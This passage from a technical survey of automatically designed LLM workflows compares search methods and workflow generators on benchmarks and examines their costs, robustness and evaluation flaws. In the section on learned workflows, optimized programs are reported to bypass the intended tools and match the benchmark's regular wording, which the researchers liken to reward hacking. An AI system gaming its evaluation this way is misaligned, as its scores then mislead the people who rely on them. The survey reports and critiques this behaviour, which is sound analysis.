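| ADAS | Any code that calls models | Little in principle, but only designs that the model thinks of |
| GPTSwarm | Edges and prompts for a given set of steps | Loops, and branches that depend on a result |
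| MaAS | Ready-made modules | New kinds of step |
| AFlow | Code, prompts and seven types of step | Different models or temperatures for different steps |
| BayesFlow | Code with a function for calling a model and, for programming tasks, one for running tests | Steps that need a search engine or database |
| FlowScout | Tool slots and model calls with set roles, such as planning or verifying | Tools outside the supplied collection, and model calls with other roles |

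These limits also make the search affordable. Yue and colleagues point out that black-box search quickly becomes too expensive if most candidates are invalid.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much AFlow depends on its library by removing every ready-made step except Custom, a model call with a free prompt. On grade-school maths, the search still produced an ensemble, in which three calls solve the problem in different ways and a fourth compares them. This workflow scored 93.1%, close to the 93.5% scored by the one found with the full library. But a direct model call scored 92.7%, so the test was too easy to show how much the library contributes.

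*A²Flow* (2025) learns its steps but has the same limit. According to *FlowScout*, those steps are still all model calls, so the search can't place a real tool in the graph.

In the workflow for Tom's car washes, a model writes out the calculation and code evaluates it. AFlow could find something close to this workflow because the researchers had already put the Programmer step in its library. But it couldn't choose the Expression type as a step's output format, because AFlow fixes the formats before the search begins.

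## How much of the gain comes from the structure that was found?

A workflow found by search usually makes more calls than a direct use of the model, has longer prompts, and puts its steps in a particular order. It may also run code. AFlow's average lead of 7.5 points over a direct call to the same model combines the effects of all these differences. Later studies make it possible to separate some of them.

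### One model in a single conversation

Most automatically designed workflows use the same model for every step, and the steps differ only in their prompts and tools. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests whether one model could play every role in such a workflow in a single conversation, without separate calls.

A workflow and a single conversation with the same model produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities if the conversation gets the same prompts in the same order, with the same history visible each time. At step t, the workflow's code reads the history h_{t−1}, picks the next step i, calls the model b with that step's prompt p_i, and adds the reply to the history. Under the condition above, both systems draw every reply from the same distribution, b(· | p_i, h_{t−1}), so the result follows by induction over the steps.

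The proposition has three conditions. Tools must always do the same thing when given the same input. The choice of the next step may depend only on the visible history and the tools' outputs. Decoding must be deterministic, or both systems must use the same random numbers. (This last condition is stricter than it needs to be, since independent draws from identical distributions would also give transcripts with the same distribution.)

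The formula also assumes that every step of the original workflow sees the whole history, but many workflows deliberately limit what each step sees. In the maths workflow, the second call receives the rationale but not the question. In an ensemble, each solver works without seeing the others' answers. The version the researchers tested keeps the whole conversation, so the second solver sees the first solver's answer before it starts. The researchers also add each step's instructions to the end of the conversation instead of changing the system prompt at the beginning. This lets the software reuse its stored computation for earlier tokens (the "KV cache"), but the model no longer reads exactly the text that the proof describes. The proof therefore doesn't settle what happens in this version, so the experiments are needed.

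These are the results with GPT-4o-mini. OneFlow is a search method from the same paper, and the costs are totals for running all six test sets:

| Benchmark | One call with reasoning | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.3 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 73.3 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
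| GSM8K | 87.1 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH | 50.9 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA | 71.2 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 78.9 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |
| Average | 75.3 | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 |
| Cost | not given | $6.28 | $4.09 | $2.14 | $1.71 |

AFlow's workflows lost 1.2 points on average, and 3.7 points on HotpotQA, when a single conversation replaced the separate calls. Running the steps as separate calls therefore accounts for at most about a third of AFlow's 3.6-point lead over one call with reasoning. OneFlow's workflows gained 0.4 points from the same change. On a seventh benchmark, TravelPlanner, the single conversation matched the success rates of both workflows at a lower cost.

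The single conversation kept the rest of the structure, since code still chose the next prompt, ran the tools and determined when to stop. The result casts doubt on giving each step its own agent and history, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the steps and their order are useful.

The savings are less certain than the accuracy. The researchers couldn't control the cache behind GPT-4o-mini, so they calculated what the runs would cost with a perfect one. They measured a real cache with Qwen3 8B on HumanEval. There, the single conversation raised input tokens by about 40%, and time per problem went from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds for AFlow's workflow and from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds for OneFlow's.

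OneFlow uses the same kind of tree search as AFlow, also with 20 rounds, but subtracts a penalty for cost from each workflow's score. Each edit takes two model calls. A "designer" proposes a change, and a "reviewer", which is given the cost of the best workflows so far, looks for a cheaper way to do the same thing. Even when run as separate calls, the resulting workflows matched AFlow's average accuracy at about a third of the cost, so much of what AFlow's workflows spent on these benchmarks did not improve accuracy. On HotpotQA, OneFlow's score and cost are identical in both versions, which suggests that the search ended with a single model call. That would mean the best structure for that benchmark was one good prompt.

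The models that ran these workflows, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3 8B, were all small. A stronger model might cope better with a long conversation full of changing roles, or might need the workflow less. Workflows that mix models are a separate case, because different models can't share a cache. The researchers ran AFlow with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the mixed workflows averaged 79.5, slightly below the 80.4 of OneFlow's workflows with Haiku alone. They describe this as a pilot study, and better-designed mixtures might do better.

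### Learned workflows and the shortcut problem

After building workflows by hand, Kumar and colleagues tried to learn both the workflows and the pseudo-tools. To learn the pseudo-tools, they had a model label each piece of reasoning in recorded runs with a short description, such as checking a suspect's alibi. The model merged labels that meant the same thing, kept up to five of the most common, and wrote a typed function for each.

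To learn a workflow, a model first writes a Python program that calls the available tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reads the code, a summary of costs and some failed examples, and rewrites the program. The learner keeps the new version if it raises accuracy on the training examples, or if training accuracy stays the same and the new version does better on a separate evaluation set.

With both parts learned, the average over eight tasks was 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the hand-built workflows. Most of that gain has little to do with arranging model calls. On three of the tasks (planning meetings, planning trips and applying basketball's rules on player contracts), at least one of the learned workflows never called a model. Those workflows were ordinary programs, sometimes with hundreds of steps, that extracted details from the question by matching text patterns and then searched for a solution.

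In the system that scored 0.76, this happened with meetings and trips. Accuracy rose from 0.37 to 1.00 on meetings and from 0.21 to 1.00 on trips. These two increases account for 82% of the total gain. On the other six tasks, average accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.68.

Kumar and colleagues compare these programs to "reward hacking", although most of the programs also worked on new examples. Planning a trip under constraints is a search problem, which code can solve well. But a program that matches text patterns relies on the benchmark's regular wording, and would probably fail if someone described the same trip in an email. It also bypasses the tools the designer meant it to use, which makes the workflow harder to understand.

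They saw no shortcuts on the three MuSR tasks, so these give a better idea of what learning a workflow is worth:

| Workflow and pseudo-tools | Murder mysteries | Tracking objects | Assigning teams | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built workflow, hand-built pseudo-tools | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Learned workflow, hand-built pseudo-tools | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Learned workflow, learned pseudo-tools | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
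| Agent loop, learned pseudo-tools | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Learning still helps here, but the gain is 0.06 to 0.11 instead of 0.21. The version with both parts learned does worse than the hand-built one on murder mysteries. An agent loop with the learned pseudo-tools does about as well as the learned workflows but costs much more. On the basketball task, a learned workflow scored 0.74 at $1.44 per 100 examples, while the loop, using the same kind of learned pseudo-tools, scored 0.72 at $68.40.

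Even the smaller gain is probably an overestimate. According to Kumar and colleagues, each learned workflow's score is the best of five iterations on the evaluation set, and choosing the best one favours lucky results. The hand-built workflows were tested on new examples. In a related search over which method and model to use for each step, the configuration with the best validation score lost more than 10 points on new examples in three of nine benchmarks, including a drop from 80% to 62% on team assignment. Scores also vary between sets of runs. For learned workflows with hand-built pseudo-tools, a longer list of results gives 0.90 instead of 0.76 on murder mysteries, and 0.77 instead of 0.26 on the basketball task.

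The baseline scores for the agent loop are also inconsistent. With hand-built pseudo-tools, the loop scores 0.62, 0.48 or 0.57 on murder mysteries, depending on the experiment. A change of model may explain some of the variation, since the comparison on 19 tasks used DeepSeek-V3.1 and the pseudo-tool experiments used DeepSeek-V3. But Kumar and colleagues present the 0.48 as a copy of the 0.62 and don't explain the difference. The learned pseudo-tools beat the baseline on every MuSR task, whichever of the three versions is used.

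Learning also changed the prompts and tools, not only the structure. In a study of medical calculations, most of the edits the learner kept lengthened the pseudo-tools' descriptions, which the model receives as prompts, by adding formulas and scoring criteria. The best evaluation score in that run came after Gemini added a tool that evaluates arithmetic expressions in code, much like the last step of the maths workflow.

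### Design rules from 28,568 workflows

Cadet and colleagues kept every working workflow from their searches, including those that performed poorly, so their collection can be used to estimate how well a typical workflow performs. Their most striking result was on a navigation puzzle, where GPT-5.4 solved 10.0% of the instances in a single attempt, while workflows built from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved 89.1%.

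The two figures are hard to compare because a workflow could make up to 20 model calls, and the search improved it on the same 20 instances used to score it. The 89.1% may be the average of the best workflow from each search. It can't be the average of all the workflows for this puzzle, which Cadet and colleagues give elsewhere as 56.1%.

GPT-5.4 was not tested with a similar amount of computing. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of solving any instance, 20 attempts would include a right answer 88% of the time, but the system would still have to recognise it. If the 10% came from a few easy instances that the model always solves, extra attempts would add nothing. GPT-5.4-mini scored 15.0% on its own, better than the larger model, so part of the problem may have been how the models wrote their answers.

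Across all 26 puzzles, the published single-attempt scores average 24% for GPT-5.4, 15% for GPT-5.4-mini and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The workflows in the collection average 17%, which is only slightly better than one attempt by GPT-5.4-mini, the better of the two models they use, and worse than one attempt by GPT-5.4. The large gains come from the few best workflows, so achieving them depends on the search finding and recognising those workflows.

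To find out what good workflows have in common, Cadet and colleagues compared workflows with and without a given feature on the same puzzle:

| Feature of the workflow | Median effect in the searches used to find the rule | Median effect in held-out searches | Puzzles with a clear effect in held-out searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with isolated solvers, then combines their answers once | −3.6 points | −4.5 points | 4 of 12 (all lower) |
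| Has solvers take turns adding to a shared document | +7.2 points | +13.5 points | 6 of 10 (all higher) |
| Has longer prompts than the median | +7.3 points | +11.8 points | 6 of 13 (all higher) |
| Has more slots for passing information into prompts | +10.2 points | +5.9 points | 7 of 13 (all higher) |

Workflows from one search descend from each other, so Cadet and colleagues were careful to put each whole search into either the training, validation or test group. They also fixed the direction of each rule before looking at the test group. The results show that the patterns recur when somebody repeats the search. They do not show that the rules apply to a new task, because the held-out searches used the same puzzles, the same fixed instances of each puzzle and the same models. The rules also come from only 13 of the 26 puzzles.

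The evidence is weakest for the rule against isolated solvers. Its held-out result has a p-value of 0.038, which is not very convincing when the researchers tested 70 candidate patterns. The shared document has stronger support, but workflows that used one cost about twice as much as the rest, averaging $0.25 per 20 instances compared with $0.12. Some of its benefit may come from the extra computing. The link between long prompts and higher scores may come from the search process. A search repeatedly edits its best workflows, so later workflows tend to score higher, and their prompts may have grown along the way whether or not the length helped.

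The shared document works much like the single conversation in the OneFlow experiments, because each step can read all the earlier work. In both studies, workflows did well without isolating their steps.

### Reusing what a search has found

A search is more worthwhile if its result also helps with other tasks. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* that optimized workflows tend to have one of a few shapes. Workflows for maths usually sample several solutions and verify them, while those for programming run the code and retry after an error. The maths shape resembles the one that did badly on Cadet and colleagues' logic puzzles, so a good structure for one kind of task can be a poor choice for another.

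SWIFT, the system built by Du and colleagues, extracts general rules and examples of good workflows from the records of earlier searches. It also extracts "output contracts", which specify the exact form of a step's output, such as "42" instead of "The answer is 42". A model then writes a workflow for a new task in a single call. Du and colleagues removed all data about the target task from the prompt. When they left out the contracts, the model wrote larger and more expensive workflows that were less accurate, apparently because it added votes and error handling to protect against bad formatting. This is some of the most direct evidence that well-defined data between steps allows a simpler structure.

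With GPT-4o-mini, SWIFT averaged 85.3% on five maths and programming benchmarks, while AFlow averaged 82.3% and a direct call 77.9%. Du and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the lead. When they replaced the names of all the steps with random strings, SWIFT kept over 93% of its average performance, and they conclude that the examples mainly transfer structure. But 93% of 85.3 is 79.3, only 1.4 points above a direct call. If the test used the same benchmarks, removing the names could have eliminated most of SWIFT's advantage over a direct call.

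In *Strategist*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 write workflows for three small Qwen3 models and save the code of each workflow in a library for later tasks. For comparison, they ran 18 hand-designed methods in six configurations each, and for each benchmark they picked the one of these 108 baselines that was most accurate on the training examples. Across 30 benchmarks, the found workflows averaged 74.7% accuracy and the chosen baselines 74.0%. The search therefore added almost no accuracy over a well-chosen baseline, but it reduced the cost of answering by 39%.

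For 10 other benchmarks, Lu and colleagues skipped the search. GPT-6 retrieved five workflows from the library, adapted them and kept the one that did best on up to 300 sample questions. Average accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 77.8% for the baselines. Almost two thirds of that gain came from two reading benchmarks, BoolQ and DROP, where the chosen workflows cost 32 and 1.9 times as much as the baseline. Old workflows can therefore be useful on new tasks, but part of the improvement comes from spending more.

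Results for newer models are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues ran workflows found with Qwen3 unchanged on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and report large gains over the best baseline. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 189%. The baseline must therefore have scored below 35%, which is implausibly low for GPT-5 and suggests that many of its answers were marked wrong because of their format. On three benchmarks without such large gaps, the gains with GPT-5 were between 0.5% and 2.2%. AFlow's searches with two different models on HumanEval also showed that a workflow can suit the model it was found with. No one seems to have tested whether found workflows still help the leading models of late 2026.

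Earlier designs don't always help within a single search either. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, repeated the ADAS method, in which a model is given every previous design before it writes the next. The best design averaged 52.2% on test questions across four benchmarks. The average was 55.9% when the model was given only the seven hand-made designs that the search started from, which made each attempt independent of the others, and 55.2% when it was given the seven best designs so far. Results varied by several points between runs, so these last two versions are about equally good. The search did improve on the best hand-made design, which scored 49.0%, but independent attempts could account for all of the improvement.

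### When a search pays for itself

El and colleagues also calculated how many questions a found workflow must answer before it repays the search. They compare the cost per correct answer. Suppose a search costs C₀, the new workflow has accuracy a and costs c per question, and the old one has accuracy a₀ and costs c₀. The new workflow becomes cheaper per correct answer after

n = C₀ / (a·c₀/a₀ − c)

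questions. For example, suppose a $30 search raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, and both workflows cost one cent per question. The search then pays for itself after 15,000 questions. If the new workflow costs 1.2 cents or more, it never does, because each correct answer costs at least as much as before.

In El and colleagues' experiments, the search broke even at about 15,000 questions for DROP and for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and only when the model ignored its earlier designs. On the other two benchmarks, no version of the search broke even. The results in *MetaAgent* (2025) are more favourable. Its automatically designed systems used fewer tokens once deployed than MetaGPT, a human-designed system, which helped offset the tokens used to design them. That comparison covers only 11 tasks in machine learning and software development.

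SWIFT writes a workflow for less than a cent, compared with about $44 for one AFlow search, but it needs records of earlier searches, which also cost money. The method therefore makes most sense for an organisation with many similar tasks.

Cost per correct answer is also a strict test, because it leaves out the value of answering more questions correctly. It suits tasks where a program can check each answer and run another attempt if it is wrong. Where wrong answers can't be caught and retried, the value of the extra correct answers matters more. If each correct answer is worth $1, the $30 search in the example pays for itself after 250 questions.

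## Can a model write a workflow from a task description?

A workflow generator is a model that writes a workflow directly from a description of a task or a single query. SWIFT uses a general model and records of earlier searches to do this, but most developers train a model for the job. Trained generators often write workflows that do better than a direct call to the same model. However, the generators are much less reliable with tools they weren't trained on, and they may write a different workflow when someone rewords a request.

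A model needs the task description and a list of the available steps, with the inputs and outputs of each. It writes the workflow as either Python code or a graph that software can run.

Developers can train a generator to imitate good workflows, or run the workflows it writes and reward it when they work. *GraphFlow* (2026) uses imitation, training a model to predict whether a good workflow from earlier runs has a dependency between each pair of steps. This requires no new runs during training, but it counts a different workflow as wrong even if it would work equally well. Most of the generators below learn from the results of running their workflows instead.

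### MetaFlow: one workflow for a whole task

In *From Search to Synthesis*, Luo, Qin and colleagues (2026) present MetaFlow, which uses Qwen3-8B and aims to write a reusable workflow for an unfamiliar task without a search. For grade-school maths, the model's input includes a task description that lists common kinds of problem, specifies the answer format and suggests a procedure: extract the numbers, identify the question, calculate step by step and return only the final number. The person who writes this description has therefore already done part of the workflow design.

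The input also lists the steps the workflow may use. In the basic set, Generate writes new text, Revise improves a text, Summarize shortens one, and Ensemble chooses between several texts or merges them. All four return plain text. The generator outputs the body of a Python function that calls these steps.

In the first of two training stages, the generator learns to write code that runs. Luo and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen-Max, write workflows for grade-school maths (GSM8K), reading comprehension (DROP) and two sets of programming problems (MBPP and HumanEval). They ran each workflow on one or two problems, kept about 1,300 that solved them, and trained the generator to imitate those workflows.

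The second stage is reinforcement learning on the same four tasks. It maximizes

J(θ) = E_(C, Ops) E_W E_p [R(W, p)]

Here C is a task, Ops is the set of available steps, W is a workflow the generator writes given C and Ops, and p is a problem from the task. R is 1 if W solves p and 0 otherwise. In each round, the generator writes several workflows for one task, the software runs them all, and GRPO updates the generator from their scores.

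All workflows in a group get the same problems, which makes the comparison less noisy. For two workflows with scores R₁ and R₂,

Var(R₁ − R₂) = Var(R₁) + Var(R₂) − 2 Cov(R₁, R₂)

An easy set of problems raises both scores, so their covariance is positive and their difference varies less. The average reward rose from 0.67 to about 0.88 in the first 35 training steps.

For the main test, the generator wrote 20 workflows per task. Luo and colleagues tried each workflow on 50 problems, then tested the best one on new problems. GPT-4o-mini ran the workflows.

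| Method | DROP | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 81.6 | 69.5 | 89.1 | 52.2 | 73.1 |
| AFlow | 83.5 | 82.9 | 90.8 | 55.8 | 78.3 |
| MetaFlow | 82.8 | 77.5 | 93.8 | 61.0 | 78.8 |
| ScoreFlow | 86.2 | 84.7 | 94.6 | 64.4 | 82.5 |

MetaFlow matches AFlow on average. It leads AFlow by 5.2 points on MATH, the only task in the table that was missing from its training. This is encouraging, but competition maths is fairly close to grade-school maths, and Luo and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper. They also list HotpotQA and HumanEval as benchmarks but leave them out of this comparison.

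MetaFlow's scores come from a small search, although Luo and colleagues describe the method as needing a single inference. The search tries 20 workflows on 50 problems, which requires 50 known answers and 1,000 runs, still far fewer than the roughly 12,000 runs of an AFlow search on MATH.

Luo and colleagues attribute part of the gap with ScoreFlow to the risk of writing one workflow for a whole task, since a faulty workflow fails on every problem. But the trial on 50 problems would have eliminated any workflow that always failed, so this risk can't explain much of the gap in the table.

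### An unfamiliar tool

In a harder test, MetaFlow received a search tool, VectorSearch, that was missing from both training stages. Its generator wrote 100 workflows for HotpotQA, and each ran on 100 questions. The baseline, a simple program that retrieves documents and then reasons, scored 0.46. The generated workflows averaged 0.29; 31 of them scored zero, and the best scored 0.74. The results followed a similar pattern on 100 new questions.

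The 69 workflows that ran averaged only about 0.42, so they were usually worse than the baseline. Failures alone therefore don't explain the low overall average, though Luo and colleagues blame them for it.

MetaFlow also took 76 attempts to find a workflow that beat the baseline. If good workflows were equally likely at any point in the sequence, probably only one or two of the 100 were better. A batch of 20, as in the main test, would then include at least one of them only 20% to 36% of the time. Running all 100 workflows on 100 questions takes 10,000 runs, nearly as many as an AFlow search. MetaFlow can therefore discover a good use for a new tool, but someone has to test many workflows to find it.

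### A new workflow for every query

Query-level generators differ mainly in how they learn and in whether they get feedback while writing:

| System | Training signal | Feedback while writing |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreFlow | Pairs of workflows, one with a higher score | None |
| FlowReasoner | Imitation, then test results, code complexity and variety | Test results, for 10 rounds |
| FlowSteer | Sound structure and right answers | A check after every edit |
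| FlowMAS | Final score, plus rewards for novel and informative partial graphs | None |
| HierFlow | No training | Test runs and a model's ratings |

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained ScoreFlow's generator, Llama-3.1-8B, on preferences between workflows. The generator wrote eight workflows for each training problem, and GPT-4o-mini ran them. Any two with different scores formed a pair, and training made the higher-scoring workflow more likely relative to the other.

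With only a few runs per workflow, luck can decide which one looks better. ScoreFlow therefore picks a pair with probability proportional to the cube of the difference in scores. If each workflow runs three times, a pair with three successes against none is 27 times as likely to be picked as a pair with two against one. The scores also enter the training loss:

L = −E[log σ(s_w r_w − (1 − s_l) r_l)]

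Here s_w and s_l are the scores of the better and worse workflow, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each r measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the generator has become to write that workflow since training began. Training raises the probability of the better workflow and lowers that of the worse one, with a stronger effect on better workflows that score high and worse ones that score low. Wang, Yang and colleagues report an 8.2% improvement over earlier methods on six benchmarks. The generator is trained and tested on problems from the same datasets, so this result doesn't show how it would do on a new kind of task.

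*FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives its workflow generator feedback during use as well as during training. The generator first learned to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning about workflows, then trained with reinforcement learning. For each query, it proposes a workflow, receives the share of tests that the resulting program passed, and tries again, for 10 rounds. With o1-mini running the workflows, the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 81.9% on three programming benchmarks, compared with 71.4% for a direct call to o1-mini.

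Reinforcement learning contributed little of this, since the same generator scored 81.5% after imitation alone. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the score from 78.9% to 80.5%. The feedback and the model that runs the workflows may matter more. On MBPP, FlowReasoner scored 92.2% with o1-mini, but Luo and colleagues report 82.2% with GPT-4o-mini, slightly below AFlow's score in their table. The method also needs tests for every request, so Gao and colleagues limited it to programming.

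### Checking the graph after every edit

*FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks the workflow itself while the generator is still building it. The generator works in an agent loop, starting with an empty graph and making one edit per turn, such as adding a step, deleting one, rewriting a prompt or putting steps in parallel. Software checks each edit and reports whether it succeeded and, if not, what went wrong and how to fix it. When the generator marks the graph as finished, a separate model runs the workflow.

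Training rewards the model for a well-formed graph and adds a reward for a correct answer only if the graph meets the structural requirements. This discourages shortcuts such as finishing after one step.

FlowSteer averaged 72.4% on 12 datasets with GPT-4o-mini running the workflows, compared with 65.9% for AFlow and 58.3% for a direct call. FlowSteer was not trained on six of the datasets. The test sets are small, with 30 problems for the AIME 2025 maths competition and 128 for each of the others. On AIME 2025, FlowSteer solved eight problems and a direct call solved three.

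The step-by-step feedback seems to account for most of FlowSteer's gain over a direct call. On the eight maths and programming datasets, FlowSteer averaged 72.2%, compared with 59.6% for a direct call. Its average fell to 61.4% without the multi-turn editing and to 61.7% without the software that checks the graph.

A generator trained with GPT-OSS-120B running its workflows also helped when stronger models ran them, without retraining. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's average from 78.4% to 87.2% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 77.5% to 86.9%. Weaker models gained more, with increases of 14.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 16.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. These gains are measured against each model alone, so extra model calls may explain part of every gain.

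### Sampling graphs, and searching without training

*FlowMAS* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to build workflow graphs with probability proportional to their reward. A workflow with a reward of 0.8 should appear twice as often as one with 0.4, so the network keeps proposing several good designs. Because a final score gives little information about a half-built graph, *FlowMAS* also rewards the network during construction for unfamiliar structures and for steps whose outputs add different information about the right answer.

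With GPT-4o-mini, FlowMAS averaged 81.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 79.5% for MaAS and 71.5% for a direct call to the model. Removing the intermediate rewards lowered FlowMAS's accuracy on HumanEval with Llama-3.1-8B from 69.6% to 62.8%.

The list of available steps also affects accuracy. Adding ten steps of little use for programming, such as one that writes a fictional story about the problem, lowered FlowMAS's accuracy on HumanEval from 69.6% to 65.6% and AFlow's from 65.1% to 58.8%.

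*HierFlow* requires no training and searches for the code of each subtask separately. For each query, a model proposes several ways to divide the task into subtasks, and another model call picks the most promising one. A model also rates the attempts at each subtask, so the method doesn't need known answers. If the attempts at a subtask keep failing or get very uneven ratings, a model revises the division.

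This approach averaged 78.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for MaAS and 72.2% for a direct call. On MATH, the full method scored 53.7%, but it scored 50.6% when it had to keep its first division of the task. Each question took about four minutes and cost two cents, which would be expensive for a service with many simple requests.

### Matching a reference graph

Some benchmarks compare a generated workflow with a reference instead of running it. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WorFBench, which has 2,146 test tasks that include calling tools, solving problems and acting in simulated environments. A model receives a task and a list of actions, then writes the subtasks and the dependencies between them.

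The scoring software first pairs subtasks with similar meanings. It then looks for the largest set of paired subtasks that have the same connections in both graphs. If this set has k subtasks, the generated graph has n and the reference has m, the score is

F1 = 2k / (n + m)

A five-step workflow that shares three correctly connected steps with a four-step reference scores 6/9, or 67%.

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both averaged 52.5% on this measure, and o1-preview averaged 51.6%. GPT-4 scored 67.3% when only the order of subtasks counted, so the dependencies were harder to get right than the order. These models are from 2024, and their scores may greatly understate what current models can do.

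Training on similar tasks raised Qwen-2-7B's score from 43.7% to 70.4%, well above GPT-4's. But on database tasks of a kind it hadn't trained on, it scored 48.7%, below GPT-4's 54.4%. The model had learned something about planning, but also what WorFBench's reference workflows look like.

A workflow's score also depends on how closely it matches a reference, so it doesn't establish whether the workflow gives the right answer. GPT-4 wrote the references, with access to correct solutions for many of the tasks, and the researchers filtered the results and checked the test set by hand. A task can have several good workflows, but a model loses points for choosing one that differs from the reference. Suppose the reference for Tom's car washes has the usual three steps: rationale, expression and evaluation. A workflow that writes a short Python program and runs it might share only the last step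 and score 40%, even though it returns the correct answer, 720. A workflow with all three steps would score 100% even if its first prompt left out the number of months and it returned 60.

A closely matching workflow can still be useful. Qiao and colleagues gave agents workflows from the trained 7-billion-parameter model as advice. In a simulated household with unfamiliar rooms, GPT-4's score rose from 28.4% to 47.0%. On a simulated shopping site, it rose by less than one point.

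Newer evaluations often add other checks. *ComfyUI-R1* (2025), which covers workflows for an image-generation program, reports separately whether every step exists and the graph has no cycles. *DRFLOW* (2026) still compares steps with a reference, but also checks whether the cited sources support each step. Neither check shows that the workflow gives a correct answer. *FlowScout* comes closer to testing this by running the workflow and scoring both its tool calls and its result.

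### The same request in different words

A generator should write much the same workflow for requests that mean the same thing, such as "How much does Tom pay in a year?" and "What is Tom's yearly cost?" *RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five variants of each of 1,255 requests from six benchmarks in maths, programming and question answering. One variant was a paraphrase, and another added a compatible requirement, such as an output format. The other three had random changes to 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of the words, with essential parts left unchanged. Five of the researchers spent two months checking by hand that the variants kept the original goal.

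For each variant, they compared the new workflow with the one the same generator had written for the original request. One score measures how many steps the two workflows share in the same order, and the other measures how many direct and indirect dependencies they share. Suppose the original request about Tom produces rationale → expression → evaluation, and the reworded one produces rationale → evaluation. Both steps in the new workflow match, but the original has three steps, so the step score is 0.8. The new workflow has one of the original's three direct or indirect dependencies, so the dependency score is 0.5.

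The table gives the average of both scores. The researchers set the temperature to zero.

| Change to the request | AFlow | ScoreFlow | RobustFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Added requirement | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Light noise | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Moderate noise | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Heavy noise | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

These are the published averages. Most are up to about 0.04 lower than the averages calculated from the individual results, but RobustFlow leads in every row either way.

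AFlow and ScoreFlow often produced different workflows for the same request, so much of the instability does not come from wording. Paraphrasing the request lowered ScoreFlow's score by only another 0.08.

RobustFlow reduces this instability in two training stages. The generator first learns to write the same workflow for all variants of a request. In the second stage, it writes several workflows for each variant, and the software runs them. The workflow with the best results becomes the preferred one for every variant. If the best results are nearly tied, the workflow with the most common structure is preferred.

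Training raised consistency for every kind of change, but mostly by making the generator more stable overall. A paraphrase still lowers RobustFlow's score by 0.09, about as much as ScoreFlow's. But light random noise lowers RobustFlow's score by only 0.08, compared with 0.21 for ScoreFlow. On question answering, RobustFlow also scored 0.79 on deliberately difficult paraphrases, a kind of change it wasn't trained on, while ScoreFlow scored 0.25.

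Rewarding only good results can make a generator less consistent. On MBPP, after the first training stage, the generator had a step score of 0.66, a dependency score of 0.66 and an accuracy of 83.9%. Further training with ScoreFlow's method raised accuracy to 86.8% but lowered the two scores to 0.49 and 0.53. RobustFlow's own second stage instead raised the scores to 0.88 and 0.85 but lowered accuracy to 81.9%. In a wider comparison across tasks, RobustFlow's accuracy was 87.8%, 6.9 points below FlowReasoner's.

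Like C_out, these scores measure consistency, not quality. AFlow's score rises under heavy noise, probably because it falls back on a generic workflow when the noise obscures the details. A low score isn't always a fault, since an added requirement may require another step.

### Predictable only after the choice

When a generator is unstable, the path is predictable only after someone has chosen a workflow and fixed it. With MetaFlow, a team can generate 20 workflows, test them and save the best. Every later request then follows the saved workflow. The instability returns if the team generates a new one, for example because the list of tools has changed.

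A query-level generator writes a separate workflow for each request. If two customers ask for the same refund in different words, one workflow might look up the order before paying while the other pays immediately. Each program would run as written, but the company could not have tested either in advance. Testing the generator on many sample requests would give a failure rate but no guarantee about the next workflow. Code can enforce a rule such as "look up the order first" on every generated workflow, but then a person has fixed that part of the structure.

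### Generating a typed graph and then training it

The proposal by Lin and colleagues goes further than any of these generators. A model would write a whole TAC, including its intermediate types, and TACSTaR would then train that TAC. No published system seems to do this, though a recent one may exist.

The workflow generator MetaFlow uses steps with typed inputs and outputs, but researchers defined the types, and nearly all of them are plain text. One exception is the output of its Decompose step, a list of subproblems with their dependencies, which was also predefined. MetaFlow and FlowSteer both train the generator but not the model that runs the workflow.

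Two papers from October 2026 come close in other ways. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* trains a generator and other parts of its system on the same score, obtained by running the finished workflow. Its definition of a workflow includes the flow of data between steps but no declared types. *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* trains a generator to imitate good workflows, then to prefer higher-scoring ones. The generator puts existing agents in order, so it can't create an Expression to pass between them.

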